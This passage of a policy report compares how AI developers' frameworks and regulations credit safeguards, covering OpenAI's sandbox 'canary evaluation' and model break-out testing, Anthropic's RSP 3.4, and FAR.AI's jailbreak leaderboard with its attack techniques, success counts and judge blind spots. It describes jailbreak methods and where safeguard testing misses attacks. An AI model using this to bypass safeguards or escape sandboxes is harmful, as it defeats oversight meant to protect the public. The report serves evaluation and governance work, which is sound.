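The framework's highest threshold, Critical, covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The 2025 version has no safeguard standard for this level. It requires OpenAI to halt development until one exists, and OpenAI wrote that it expects to update the framework before any model reaches the threshold.

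Constantin (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach. Two weeks later OpenAI gave Astra the Critical rating. The company therefore seems to have worked out at least part of the standard while testing the model that would have to meet it. This lets the company base the standard on what the model can do, but it also tempts the company to require only safeguards it can build before the planned release.

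OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the newer procedure. A model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model to behave well. It trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. The company also says it now uses safety cases. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

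At each stage, OpenAI judges whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access. This comes closer than the 2025 framework did to assessing the layers together, but it is still a judgment rather than a measurement of how often all the layers fail together. The post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review it.

The 2025 framework contains one useful idea for testing a sandbox, a "canary evaluation", in which testers put the model in a deliberately weaker sandbox. If the model can't escape, the stronger sandbox will probably contain it too. If it escapes, the company has been warned but still doesn't know how much stronger the real sandbox needs to be.

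### Anthropic's "strong argument"

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to release a model above a capability threshold only after putting in place a defined set of protections, called the ASL-3 safeguards, and carrying out a follow-up assessment.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic plans to keep classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It will also keep access controls, red-teaming, bug bounties and security measures against theft.

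The policy recommends that all AI developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights. According to the policy, this will probably require a strong case that jailbreakers would find it hard to bypass the safeguards reliably and for long. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation itself but doesn't guarantee it.

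The gap is wider for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new weapons. Anthropic recommends safeguards that even well-funded teams would be unlikely to bypass reliably. For its own part, it plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying threats and advise policymakers. It doesn't say it expects to meet the recommendation for these models. This is consistent with its admission that a determined state would have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards.

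Outsiders could in principle check the comparison between new classifiers and the initial ones by running the same attacks on both. But a classifier that matches its 2025 predecessor against the attacks of 2025 may do much worse against newer attacks. The policy also doesn't specify what miss rate or how many red-teaming hours would make an argument "strong". Anthropic says that it can't yet specify which evaluations or mitigations will be enough, and that developers may have very different ideas of a good assessment. Its preferred solution is for third parties to judge the arguments.

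Anthropic makes its own argument in *Risk Reports*, which assess overall risk based on the models' abilities, the possible threats and the safeguards in use. The company publishes them with some passages removed and aims to have outsiders review them. A change in April gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review and approve the reviewers, according to the version history on the company's website (Anthropic, 2026). The trust is a separate body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, so its approval power makes it harder for management to pick a friendly reviewer.

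One of the policy's more measurable goals applies to models that could automate AI research. Anthropic plans to improve its internal red team until it is better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, which the company could check by comparing the jailbreaks each group finds. A team that met this goal could still miss the same jailbreaks as the bounty participants, but its failure to break a safeguard would be much stronger evidence that the safeguard works than an ordinary team's failure.

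Anthropic promises less in version 3 of its RSP than in earlier versions because it no longer commits to reaching an acceptable level of risk regardless of what competitors do. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI considers it better, on balance, for the company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice. GovAI thinks that whether the change does good overall depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

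### When safeguards replace further analysis

A company that already has strong safeguards may spend less time finding out how dangerous its next model is. Anthropic may analyse a capability threshold in less detail when the corresponding mitigations are in place. In its framework, OpenAI expects most releases to reuse existing safeguards and need little new stress-testing.

Assuming that a model has a dangerous capability saves effort that the company can put into red-teaming. If Anthropic already treats a model as able to help someone make a known weapon, another month of confirmatory tests would not change which protections the company applies. The assumption is also cautious, since the safeguards apply even if the model turns out to be less dangerous than the company feared.

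The same assumption is no longer cautious when a company is judging whether its safeguards are strong enough. Suppose attackers get past the safeguards 1% of the time, and the model then gives them a 2% chance of building a weapon, for an overall chance of 0.02%. If the next model gives them a 10% chance, the overall chance rises fivefold to 0.1% with the same safeguards. A company that knows only that both models are above the threshold will not notice the increase.

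The safeguard may also work less well on the new model, as Li and colleagues found when they tested a guard across model families. A company that shortens the capability analysis for a new model should spend some of the time it saves on retesting the safeguard with that model. Otherwise the safety argument depends almost entirely on a safeguard that the company tested with an older model.

### How other developers compare

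Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also allows the company to release a dangerous model if its safeguards are adequate. When a model reaches what the company calls a critical capability level, the developers prepare a safety case covering the mitigations. The company makes the model generally available only if an internal governance body finds the case adequate. Like OpenAI, Google DeepMind largely chooses its own standard of proof.

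Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' policies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each policy on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 policies would score 54%, so closing many of the gaps doesn't require new science.

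Their ideal framework includes a rule for giving safety credit. A company should first decide how much risk it will accept. It should then set the protection required at each level of ability, and use a risk model to show that this protection keeps the remaining risk below the limit. For example, a model that passes a virology test might need safeguards that withstand 1,000 hours of expert red-teaming. But every company scored below 25% on defining the risk it would accept, and without that limit nobody can tell whether 1,000 hours is too many or too few.

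Stelling and colleagues also found little independent oversight. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit. Many policies used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions, which makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a company kept its commitments.

The scores describe what the companies' policies committed them to in 2025, and Anthropic has since rewritten its policy. They don't measure how well any company's safeguards work. A company with a vague policy could have excellent classifiers, so assessing safeguards also requires attacking the actual products.

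### The FAR.AI standard

The research organisation FAR.AI tested seven models from four companies in June and July 2026 and proposed a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It sent its attacks through the companies' programming interfaces, so each result covers the model together with any filters the company runs there. Because an attack has to get past the model's and the filters' defences together, the results don't depend on assuming that the layers fail independently.

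To meet the standard, a system's safeguards must stop known or easily found jailbreaks from reliably producing usable instructions for hacking or for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The researchers wrote 72 harmful requests in each of five domains, treating radiological and nuclear weapons as one. They count a jailbreak as *universal* if it works on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

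The researchers built the attacks from 67 common techniques, such as inventing a persona, encoding the text or asking the model to fill the gaps in a fictional technical manual. The techniques can combine into more than 100 million attacks. They tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together. Each attack had to succeed on four of eight requests in a domain, then on half of another 24, before they ran it on all 72.

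| System | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |

Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fail the standard: more than three quarters of the expert's attacks were universal against Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and nearly half were against Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks, and neither did the same two companies' newer models, so the standard is evidently achievable with existing methods.

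An overall total can hide changes within a domain. The expert found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, so a customer concerned about hacking would see no improvement.

The dollar figures are for an attacker who has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing systems than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

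### What a pass on the FAR.AI test leaves open

If none of 1,000 random attacks succeeds, the share of universal jailbreaks is below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. Out of 100 million possible attacks, that could still leave up to about 300,000 universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues therefore say that failing the test proves that a system lacks state-of-the-art security, but passing doesn't prove that it is secure.

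The automatic judge also undercounts successful attacks. The researchers compared it with human labels on 600 answers and found that it counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes. If it missed that share of every attack's successes, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely enough to count as universal, and one that worked on 90% of requests would score 69% and not count.

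The judge did worst in biology, where it missed about a third of the successes. If it missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score below 75%. The misses must be uneven, because the researchers did find universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3. The judge may mostly miss vague answers, and the best jailbreaks may produce few of those. Still, the reported jailbreak counts are probably too low. Timm and colleagues say this doesn't affect the comparison between companies, which seems right given how far apart the results are. It matters more for the claim that a particular system had no universal jailbreaks.

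The test also leaves out dynamic attacks, which change in response to the system's replies. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that these can be especially effective against the best-defended systems but consider them too expensive to run at this scale. Fable 5 had no universal jailbreaks for hacking in this test, but the UK AI Security Institute's red-teamers got past its safeguards on single questions.

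The researchers tested only the complete systems, so a pass doesn't show whether trained refusals or classifiers produced it. They also sent no requests through agent software or the companies' chat apps, and the result for Fable 5 probably doesn't cover answers from its fallback model.

The result may also be out of date. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, and Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August. FAR.AI plans to update its leaderboard when companies release new models, so a new classifier on an existing model would not trigger another test.

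### Broader benchmarks

FAR.AI covers only a few extreme dangers. MLCommons, an industry consortium, also tests chatbots on more ordinary ones, such as hate speech and bad medical advice. Its AILuminate benchmark lists "bare models" separately from complete "AI systems", so readers can see whether a grade includes guardrails. MLCommons grades each one against a reference system. If the reference gives unacceptable answers to 10% of the prompts, a model that does so for 8% is "Good". Adding a filter that blocks more than half of the model's unacceptable answers would bring its rate below 5% and raise its grade to "Very Good". The better grade would be fair for the filtered product, but not for the model downloaded without the filter.

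How a benchmark combines its results can matter as much as whether it tests the model alone or the whole system. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each request in several ways and placed it in a simulated workplace. When they scored each item by the model's worst response instead of the average, safety scores fell by 14 to 37 points. An attacker can choose the wording that works best, so the lower score is more relevant to deliberate misuse.

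The researchers also asked 21 people to try their dashboard. Twenty felt they understood what the score meant, but only ten felt they understood what it did not represent. A safety grade that doesn't state its test configuration could easily mislead such readers.

The US standards agency NIST has issued voluntary guidance on managing misuse risk and on reporting benchmark results. The guidance sets no threshold that a safeguard must meet to be credited.

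### European and American law

Emmerson and colleagues explain that Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to assess and mitigate "systemic" risks. The Act doesn't specify which technical evaluations provide meaningful evidence about those risks.

A Code of Practice gives more detail, and companies can sign it to show that they comply. It names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale hacking; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. Its safety and security chapter lists input and output filters as possible mitigations. Companies should also assess whether their mitigations work as planned and whether attackers can get around them. They can therefore get credit for an external safeguard even though the legal duty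 concerns the model. Signatories have to give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, so someone outside the company reads their argument.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the Code and California's law. It notes that OpenAI's separate Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. A safeguard could therefore be sufficient under one document but need more evidence under the other.

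According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits to considering at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration increases the risk. A guard classifier can change in less than six months. Anthropic substantially changed Fable 5's within two months of release. The Code also calls for an update when a company has reason to think its justification for accepting the risk no longer holds. This could cover a weakened classifier, but only if the company measures the classifier and notices that it has weakened.

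For AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, such as many used in hiring, Article 25 requires a written agreement between the system's provider and the suppliers of its components. The agreement must give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply with the Act. A company that buys a guard classifier from an outside supplier for such a system could use this requirement to ask for error rates and notice of updates, but the article doesn't specify how low the error rates must be.

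California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework that also covers their internal use of models. Stelling and colleagues report that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The possible fines make companies' promises about safeguards more credible, but they also give companies a reason to promise little. A company can be caught breaking a commitment to a miss rate below 1%, but probably not a commitment to use "appropriate" classifiers.

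### Where the requirements stop

Most of these rules allow credit for external safeguards but don't specify how to calculate it. The last column of the table lists questions that an evaluator would have to settle separately.

| Regime | What it assesses | When safeguards count | Who checks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | The model's abilities, then its safeguards separately | When the Safeguards Report shows that they sufficiently minimise the risk | Internal group, management and the board; outsiders if OpenAI asks them | Acceptable residual risk; joint failures of layers |
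| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | Overall risk from models with their safeguards | When they support a strong argument | Anthropic, with external review of some reports | The test results that make an argument strong |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Dangerous abilities, then a safety case | When the safety case is adequate | Internal governance body | A numerical standard for "adequate" |
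| FAR.AI Minimal Standard 1.0 | The system behind the company's programming interface | Whenever they stop an attack in the test | FAR.AI | Adaptive attacks; each layer's share of the credit; retesting after a classifier changes |
| AILuminate | Bare models and complete systems, listed separately | When they are part of the tested system | MLCommons | How a filter performs around a different model |
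| NIST guidance | Misuse risk and benchmark results | At the developer's judgment | Nobody, since it is voluntary | A pass mark for safeguards |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk, and their mitigations | When the company can justify the remaining risk | The company, outside evaluators in some cases, and the AI Office | Required miss rates; how soon to retest a changed classifier |
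| California's SB 53 | The developer's published framework | As the framework provides | The state, which can seek fines | What counts as a violation; how strong a safeguard must be |
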